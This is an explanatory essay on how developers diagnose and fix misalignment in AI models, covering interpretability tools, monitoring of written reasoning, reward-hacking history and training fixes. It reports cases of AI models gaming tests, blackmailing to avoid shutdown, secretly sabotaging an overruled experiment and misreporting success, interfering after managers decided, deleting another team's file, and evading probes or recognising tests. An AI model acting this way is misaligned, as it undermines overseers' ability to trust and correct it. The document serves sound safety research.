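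The forecaster's yes-or-no predictions were 69.7 per cent accurate on a test set in which failure increased in half the cases. In the original test set, failure increased in only about 22 per cent of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both outcomes, then in 100 such cases it would correctly predict about 15 of the 22 increases and raise about 24 false alarms. That could be good enough to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to approve or reject them automatically.

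Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster's information to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset. Models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Predictions may also become more specific. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

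These forecasts answer part of the sceptic's objection, because developers can make them before training a model and then check whether they were right. But Chen and colleagues forecast only the effects of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and only for kinds of failure they had named in advance. They have not tested their method on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI suspects in the Hugging Face breach.

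## Reading the cause inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model between the sentence that triggers a failure and the failure itself. They read the model's activations, then change them to see whether the behaviour changes too. Retraining can identify the training data that led to the failure, and rerunning the model can identify the sentence that triggers it, but neither shows what happens in between.

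### Finding a pattern and testing it

Activations come from small units called neurons, each of which produces one number. Astral Codex Ten's guide to the field, *The Story So Far*, explains that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. The model spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, so researchers, who first hoped to find a separate neuron for each concept, now look for patterns across neurons.

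The simplest tool is a linear probe. Imagine a model with only three neurons, whose developer wants to detect cheating. Engineers record the activations while the model processes examples of cheating and of honest work, and average each group:

cheating: (0.7, 0.1, 0.6)

honest: (0.1, 0.1, −0.2)

difference d: (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Researchers score a new set of activations by multiplying each number by the matching number in d and adding the results. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7. A high score suggests cheating, but the probe may be detecting another difference between the two groups, such as code length.

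To find out whether the pattern affects behaviour, the engineers can remove it while the model runs:

(0.5, 0.3, 0.5) − 0.7 × d = (0.08, 0.3, −0.06)

The new activations score zero. The engineers can also add more of d, which researchers call steering. The pattern probably helps cause the cheating if the model cheats less when it is removed and more when more is added, and random changes of the same size have neither effect. This is the same reasoning as in a rerun, except that the changed condition is inside the model.

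To use a probe, researchers need to know what they are looking for. When they don't, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The network must be able to rebuild the original activations from this list. Each position in the list is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. Researchers, or another AI model, label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

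With so many features to choose from, some will seem meaningful by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance matches. If researchers check 100,000 meaningless features against a behaviour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, they should expect about 100 false discoveries. Méloux and colleagues also cite studies in which common interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

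Changing the activations is a good defence against such mistakes and can also prevent a bad fix. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied cases in which the model tried to get more permissions by hacking the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, so blocking them was a plausible fix, but the model became more aggressive when Anthropic tried it. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model had been using these features to recognise a risk and hold back.

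### Why a model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9

In 2024 people noticed that language models often said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had just built a tool that could help find the reason. Choi, Huang and colleagues had published an English description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the Llama model that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). To write the descriptions, they collected the texts that activated each neuron most and trained another AI model to summarise what those texts had in common.

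In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky describes the demonstration that followed. The researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, and it chose 9.11. They looked for neurons that had been strongly active, especially at the word "bigger". According to the neurons' descriptions, some of the strongest responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates in general, or to Bible verses. On a calendar, 9/11 comes after 9/9, just as verse 11 comes after verse 9 in a chapter of the Bible. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

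Yudkowsky strongly praised the work because he had never before seen anyone correct a language model's mistake by finding an influence inside the model and removing it. But he said the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program. He also warned that knowing roughly which topics millions of positions respond to is different from knowing everything that even one of them means.

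His reservation is fair, but unlike a rerun, the demonstration gave engineers a prediction they could check before deciding what to change. If dates and verses cause the mistake, Llama should do better at comparing 9.9 with 9.87, which doesn't look like either. The demonstration was more useful as a diagnosis than as a repair, since a model whose date neurons were permanently suppressed would probably get worse at questions about dates. It would also have been stronger if the researchers had suppressed other, equally active neurons as a control.

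A user commenting on *Introducing Transluce* repeated the method on a spelling mistake in which Llama had counted no r's in "berry". Neurons linked to Indian cities and currency were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two r's.

### How a model comes to invent an answer

In 2025, Anthropic traced a more consequential failure, in which a model that has learned to say "I don't know" still sometimes makes things up. Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination explains why a newly pretrained model has to guess at birthdays it has never seen, but it doesn't explain this later failure.

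Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people. A group of features that led the model to decline was active by default. When the question contained a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppressed the default, so the model answered. When the question contained an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default stayed active and the model said it did not know.

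The researchers then activated the features for a known answer while asking about Michael Batkin, which made the model answer fairly consistently that he played chess. Suppressing the features for unknown names produced the same kind of result. So these features affected whether the model answered, even when it lacked the information to answer correctly.

The same failure can happen without any interference. In this model, recognising a name could be enough to switch off the default, even when the model doesn't know the fact it was asked for. If Claude had seen someone's name many times but had learned little else about that person, it might begin an answer and fill the gap with a guess. This explanation suggests that developers should look for further errors in questions about people whose names are familiar to the model but whose details are not. They could then add such cases to the training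 that teaches the model to decline.

The method worked on short, simple questions, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Anthropic's researchers needed hours to understand what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. They wrote that both the method and how they interpreted its results would have to improve before they could follow chains of thought thousands of words long. By comparison, the transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were millions of tokens long.

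### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad advice sometimes answered unrelated questions maliciously. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, chose the features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one.

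One feature had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made them give fewer. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activated it most were quotations from morally dubious characters.

This makes the strange breadth of the effect easier to understand. Pretraining text contains many villains, and a model needs some representation of them to predict what they say. Fine-tuning on bad car advice may strengthen one of these existing representations rather than teach the model each kind of bad behaviour separately. That would explain why the model also recommended robbing a bank.

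The evidence is good because the researchers changed the feature in both directions, which guards against the dead salmon problem. But people chose the label "toxic persona" after reading examples, and other features also affected the misalignment. The experiment doesn't fully explain why training on one kind of bad answer strengthens the persona more than training on another.

The feature could still be useful as a warning of problems that the usual test misses. In some models trained on mostly correct answers mixed with some incorrect ones, it became more active even though the test found no misaligned answers.

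### A search for a planted flaw

These researchers all knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Someone investigating a new model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) arranged a game at Anthropic to test whether investigators could succeed without that knowledge.

Researchers first gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about these reward models' flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Next they trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

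Four teams then searched for anything worrying about the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

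The result supports the view that access matters, but only four teams took part, and the successful ones had two advantages over the fourth. The training data probably helped a great deal, because it contained documents that openly described the flaws the model was exploiting. An ordinary training set would rarely be so explicit.

In a later paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a model with the same planted flaw. Agents with the researchers' new tool found the cause more often than agents without it, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. For this flaw at least, reading the activations could partly make up for not having the training data.

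### Translating activations into English

The new tool describes a set of activations in a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes the description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

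FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two copies could have developed a private code that looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

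The tool helped explain a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first obvious hint, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The switch seemed to come from a persistent internal assumption that the user's first language was not English.

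This led the researchers to suspect a particular mistake in the training data. If someone had translated foreign users' questions into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess each user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. They would have to retrain the model without those examples to confirm the explanation, but because they predicted the examples before finding them, the evidence is better than if they had only noticed a suspicious pattern afterwards.

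In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer, though someone reading only the transcript might conclude that it had lied about what the calculator returned. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the number, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method also showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the calculator's. A developer would probably want to train the model to mention such conflicts, a narrower remedy than trying to make it more honest in general.

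The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and true statements were more likely to recur across neighbouring words. Investigators should therefore be wary of a single incriminating sentence, even one that fits their suspicions.

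Errors also add up when investigators read many descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test by reading descriptions at 50 points in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any of them contained such a sign. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false sign, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

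The tool did much better than this. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. So the rate of false signs must have been far below 1 per cent, at least for this question and this kind of transcript.

### Whether written reasoning can stand in for a mechanism

Chains of thought are in English, so they are much easier to read than activations. Both investigations of the Hugging Face breach depended on them. A chain of thought can substitute for a mechanistic explanation only if it usually includes what influenced the model.

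In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most set-ups they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

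METR's Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng (2025) objected that these hints were so easy that a model could use them without any written working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, they gave models clues that took several steps to use, and the chain of thought nearly always showed the models using them. So written reasoning seems to be a good record of calculations that a model can't do without it. An agent that breaks into a company over many hours has to plan a lot, and its written reasoning will probably show the plan. But its reason for breaking in may be as simple as an easy hint, and such a reason can influence every step without being written down.

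In an especially clear example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

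Written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, fewer tasks will require the written reasoning that Von Arx and Deng found so informative. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could get worse as the technology develops.

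Probes may catch some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a pattern of activations that accompanies reward hacking in open models. The researchers found it by comparing simple, artificial coding examples. The pattern also appeared in response to ordinary web text about cheating machines and computers designed to do well only on speed tests, which suggests that it represents something more general than a coding habit. Probes for the pattern caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

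Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Its finding that three leading open models hacked in 50 to 96 per cent of runs depends on a broad definition of hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory. The title also overstates the evidence. A pattern associated with cheating can be active because a model is cheating, avoiding cheating, or working on a task that mentions cheating. Anthropic's failed attempt to block the security features shows how much this difference can matter.

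### How much of a model researchers can explain

All these successes concern small parts of a model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) illustrates how difficult a full explanation is. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Hilton works, trained tiny networks to perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it. Their standard for understanding is demanding, but Llama 3.1 405B has almost a billion times as many weights as the 432-weight network.

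Two of the best-known interpretability teams have given up full explanation as their main goal. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced this change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The team now chooses practical safety problems and measures whether a method helps solve them. In some cases the best method has little to do with activations. To investigate why models resisted being shut down, for example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the wording of the models' instructions.

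This shift followed disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams using them on the same model found different features, and that features with neat labels often turned out to be vague. One that researchers had taken to mean "God" could respond to any text with a religious or awe-inspiring tone. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

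A year after Nanda's announcement, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had spent years trying to break models into parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of the mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but that translating the models' internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

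These statements strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody understands a language model the way IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue, because the people who made them have every reason to promote interpretability. They are weaker evidence that developers can't find the causes of failures, because the engineers who traced the Russian answers to a mistake in the data did not need to know how the model forms a sentence in Russian.

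Some researchers think the field gave up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one famous image model, they could make sense of hardly any neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems, and reports that later design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the figures for language models come from preliminary checks and that the largest example covers a hand-picked part of one model. Even if researchers knew what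 each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how billions of connections between neurons produce a decision.

### What a partial reading can add to an investigation

A partial reading of a model's internals can help most when several explanations fit the transcript. After the incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, researchers could not tell whether newer models behaved better in simulations because of better training or because they recognised a test. Henry summarises an earlier case in which Anthropic used activations to examine this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80 per cent of them it wrote that it suspected a test.

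Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns that might represent this suspicion, such as by comparing activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with activations for "The following is a real scenario". When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing some of them raised misaligned behaviour to between 8 and 9 per cent, though with most it stayed between 0 and 5. Random changes had neither effect. The earlier model had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios, so Sonnet 4.5 still seemed somewhat better, though its original score of zero had made it look better than it was.

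Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can't fully settle whether its good behaviour is real, because the suppression may remove more than the suspicion or leave some of it in place. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mainly reminded the model of its principles, in which case suppressing that recognition could have weakened those principles too. On Mythos Preview, according to Astral Codex Ten, the same kind of suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful requests but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. It is unclear whether that model's good behaviour was real or the suppression was incomplete.

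A reading may also fail in new conditions. Henry cites a 2021 study of a neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset and the pattern disappeared. Other researchers have trained models so that a probe detected none of the behaviour it was built to find, though they needed access to the probe or control over the training. Using a probe to investigate a failure is safer than penalising a model whenever the probe flags something. The penalty could accidentally make the probe miss the behaviour, because the model may learn to represent the penalised concept in another way.

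OpenAI should still be able to read the internal activations of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though the original activations are gone. If it kept the exact text the model processed, it could run that text through the stored weights again and compute nearly the same activations. This would be much safer than restarting the agents, because the model would not have to write anything or use any tools.

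OpenAI could then build a probe from the training tasks in which the model had earned rewards for cheating, and see whether the same pattern of activations appeared when agents attacked Hugging Face. A match would support OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour came from training, especially if the pattern was weaker in agents that refused to join. Researchers could also compare activations from when agents wrote about the scorer with those from when they wrote about solutions, and check which the activations resembled when the chain of thought mentioned neither. To test whether either pattern caused the attack, they would have to suppress it and let the model continue in a simulation.

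Activations recomputed from stored text will be wrong wherever that text differs from what the model originally processed. Wijk and colleagues checked stored transcripts and found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7 per cent of them. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful changes.

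## Whether fixes hold in new situations and stronger models

Once developers have found the cause of a failure, they still need a fix, and some fixes work more broadly than others. Suppose the developer of the billing agent changes its training to stop it from deleting failing tests. The developer would also want the agent to stop related tricks, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes, and would want the stronger model it trains next year not to delete tests either. Developers can often stop a particular failure, but they have had much less success with related failures and with later models.

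### Ten years of reward hacking

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for getting ahead. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

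The cause was easy to see, and OpenAI could have fixed the problem in this one game by rewarding progress along the course. It suggested addressing the wider problem by having agents learn from human demonstrations or ratings. Developers later relied heavily on ratings, and some models learned to please the people who rated them, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

The problem predates 2016. Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm, describes a program that paused Tetris forever when it was about to lose. In another early experiment, simulated creatures were meant to evolve ways to run or swim, but some evolved to be very tall and fall over, which the program counted as moving fast.

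Palisade Research told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat fairly. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of 123 runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they give no sign that OpenAI fixed the problem between the two models.

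Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of its past tests and confirmed cases in which agents had cheated successfully. In some, the agent used information it would not have had in the real situation the test imitated.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that five leading models had all cheated on security tasks it gave them, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the cheating rates as 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each OpenAI model had 475 runs, so the standard error of the difference between any two of their rates is about 2 percentage points, and all three could have had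 the same underlying rate.

Researchers have understood the general cause of reward hacking throughout this decade. It explains the boat, the chess games and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it is too general for developers to predict where the next gap in a score will be. Engineers in 1954 likewise knew that metal could crack under repeated loads, but they could not predict from this which part of the Comet would fail. Developers have become good at closing individual gaps after someone finds them, but they have not found a way to write scores without gaps or to train models that reliably avoid exploiting them.

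### The gap between the best and worst models

The latest figures are more encouraging for some developers. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

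| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Their developers all train large networks in broadly similar ways, so those methods don't make frequent cheating unavoidable. The British institute had already concluded from its own test that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, as well as on the model's ability. This is good evidence that developers learn something from failures. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, and the top of Gray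 Swan's margin of error for the newer model is only 7.8 per cent.

The rates do not show what the more successful developers did differently, so other companies cannot copy it. A low overall rate may also hide frequent bad behaviour in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Results also depend on the test, since Opus 5 attacked an outsider in only 1 per cent of the British institute's simulations. Newer models may score better partly because they recognise when they are being tested.

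Agents that behave well alone may also behave badly in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, with 34 per cent of agents cheating afterwards.

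Vaid's results make it more likely that the message board really did spread the misconduct in the Hugging Face breach, though the agents and tasks were different. They also affect how much comfort anyone should take from a low individual rate. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will cheat is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If agents share a record of their work, one agent's cheating may be enough to lead others to cheat. A model that rarely cheats on its own may also be less likely to copy others, so developers would need to measure both how often it cheats on its own and how often it copies.

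### Training on the answer and training on the reasons

A fix for one failure is more likely to prevent related ones if it changes more than the response to a familiar situation. Researchers can test this by trying the fix on situations they held back while developing it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for instructions against cheating. It plants opportunities to cheat that a program can detect, then varies how much the agent's instructions reveal about them. An instruction that prevents only the cheats it describes will not protect a developer from cheats that nobody has thought of.

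*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study, published by Anthropic, of fixes made through training. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers in the 2026 study considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance for acting as an agent. It seemed to treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs do in fiction.

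Part of their evidence was that better safety data reduced the misconduct. This supports their explanation less than it may seem to, because a fix can work without addressing the original cause. But they also found that misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that this stage was causing it. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if their explanation were right.

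The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training for Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values in the answers | 3% |
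| Almost three times as much training of that kind | 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right action but made little difference. The last row is the most surprising, because the advice conversations looked much less like the test. In them, the AI only discussed a dilemma that the user faced. This training used about 3 million tokens, 1/28 as many as the row above.

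The difference between the methods was clearest on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on test-like dilemmas can therefore be worse than useless as a safety measure, because it stops the test from revealing the problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

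Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues explain their results by saying that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The results fit this, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. For the advice data, Claude had rewritten each answer to bring it closer to the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This step made a large difference, and without it the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also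 have changed something else that nobody measured.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in related experiments the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. So developers can make a fix that works beyond the cases they trained on, even without a mechanistic explanation. But the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training tasks reward that behaviour. OpenAI suspects that this kind of training played a part in the Hugging Face breach.

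### What appeared in later models

Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds: secretly sabotaging work, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

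In the sabotage scenario, an agent in a fictional AI laboratory objected to an experiment that would remove parts of another model's ability to describe itself, but its managers overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overwrote a file with zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when a manager asked directly about unreported changes.

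Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, and the Claude models never did. But Claude models often interfered openly without permission: Opus 4.5 in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. On this evidence, Anthropic was more successful at teaching Claude not to hide its actions than at teaching it to accept a decision. The researchers warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models, and that they had adjusted the scenario to elicit failures particularly from Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

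Claude's good record on secrecy did not last. In July, Mythos 5 created fake identities while attacking a stranger's software project. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it found in that summer's security incidents. It has since added tests modelled on those incidents, including a security task with no permitted solution. These tests should catch a repeat of those failures, but they may miss a new kind, as the earlier tests did. Anthropic also says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

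In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is much gloomier than *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, but the two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly in experiments on older models, that some training generalizes much better than other training, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The remark is significant because Anthropic relies on such training.

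Each new model also puts every earlier fix at risk. If a developer has made 20 fixes, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the move to a new model, the chance that all of them survive is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The developer would then have to find the broken fixes and repair them, and do the same for every later model.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Developers might keep up with new models by using AI to find fixes faster. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI research agents had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) adds that Claude tried to cheat 2.4 per cent of the time.

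This is an impressive result for failures people have already identified and learned to measure. An agent can try many remedies and keep whichever improves the score most, but it could also raise the score by making a failure harder to detect. Even honest agents could repeat the mistake of training on situations too much like the test. The experiment also provides little evidence about large models, or about failures that nobody has defined, such as agents making a shared message board before anyone knew they would. Researchers would learn more from giving the agents one set of tests to work with and judging their fixes on another, using a stronger model.

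### An attempt that cannot be repeated

People could try again after all of these failures. Yudkowsky expects that to end once AI systems are powerful enough to kill everyone, because a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to try again. In a 2026 essay, he compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth for years but can't go and repair after launch.

One of his examples is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992. It flew for 11 months and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes, then exploded as the spacecraft readied its engine. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in space.

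The other is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could correct mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a method of correcting errors can't help with an error that disables the method.

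He argues that developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that are unable to defeat humanity. A capable system that reasons well will know whether it could win, so its behaviour when it cannot is weak evidence of how it will behave when it can. He compares relying on that evidence to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. He concludes that developers must rely on what they learned under different conditions, and must apply it correctly at the first attempt.

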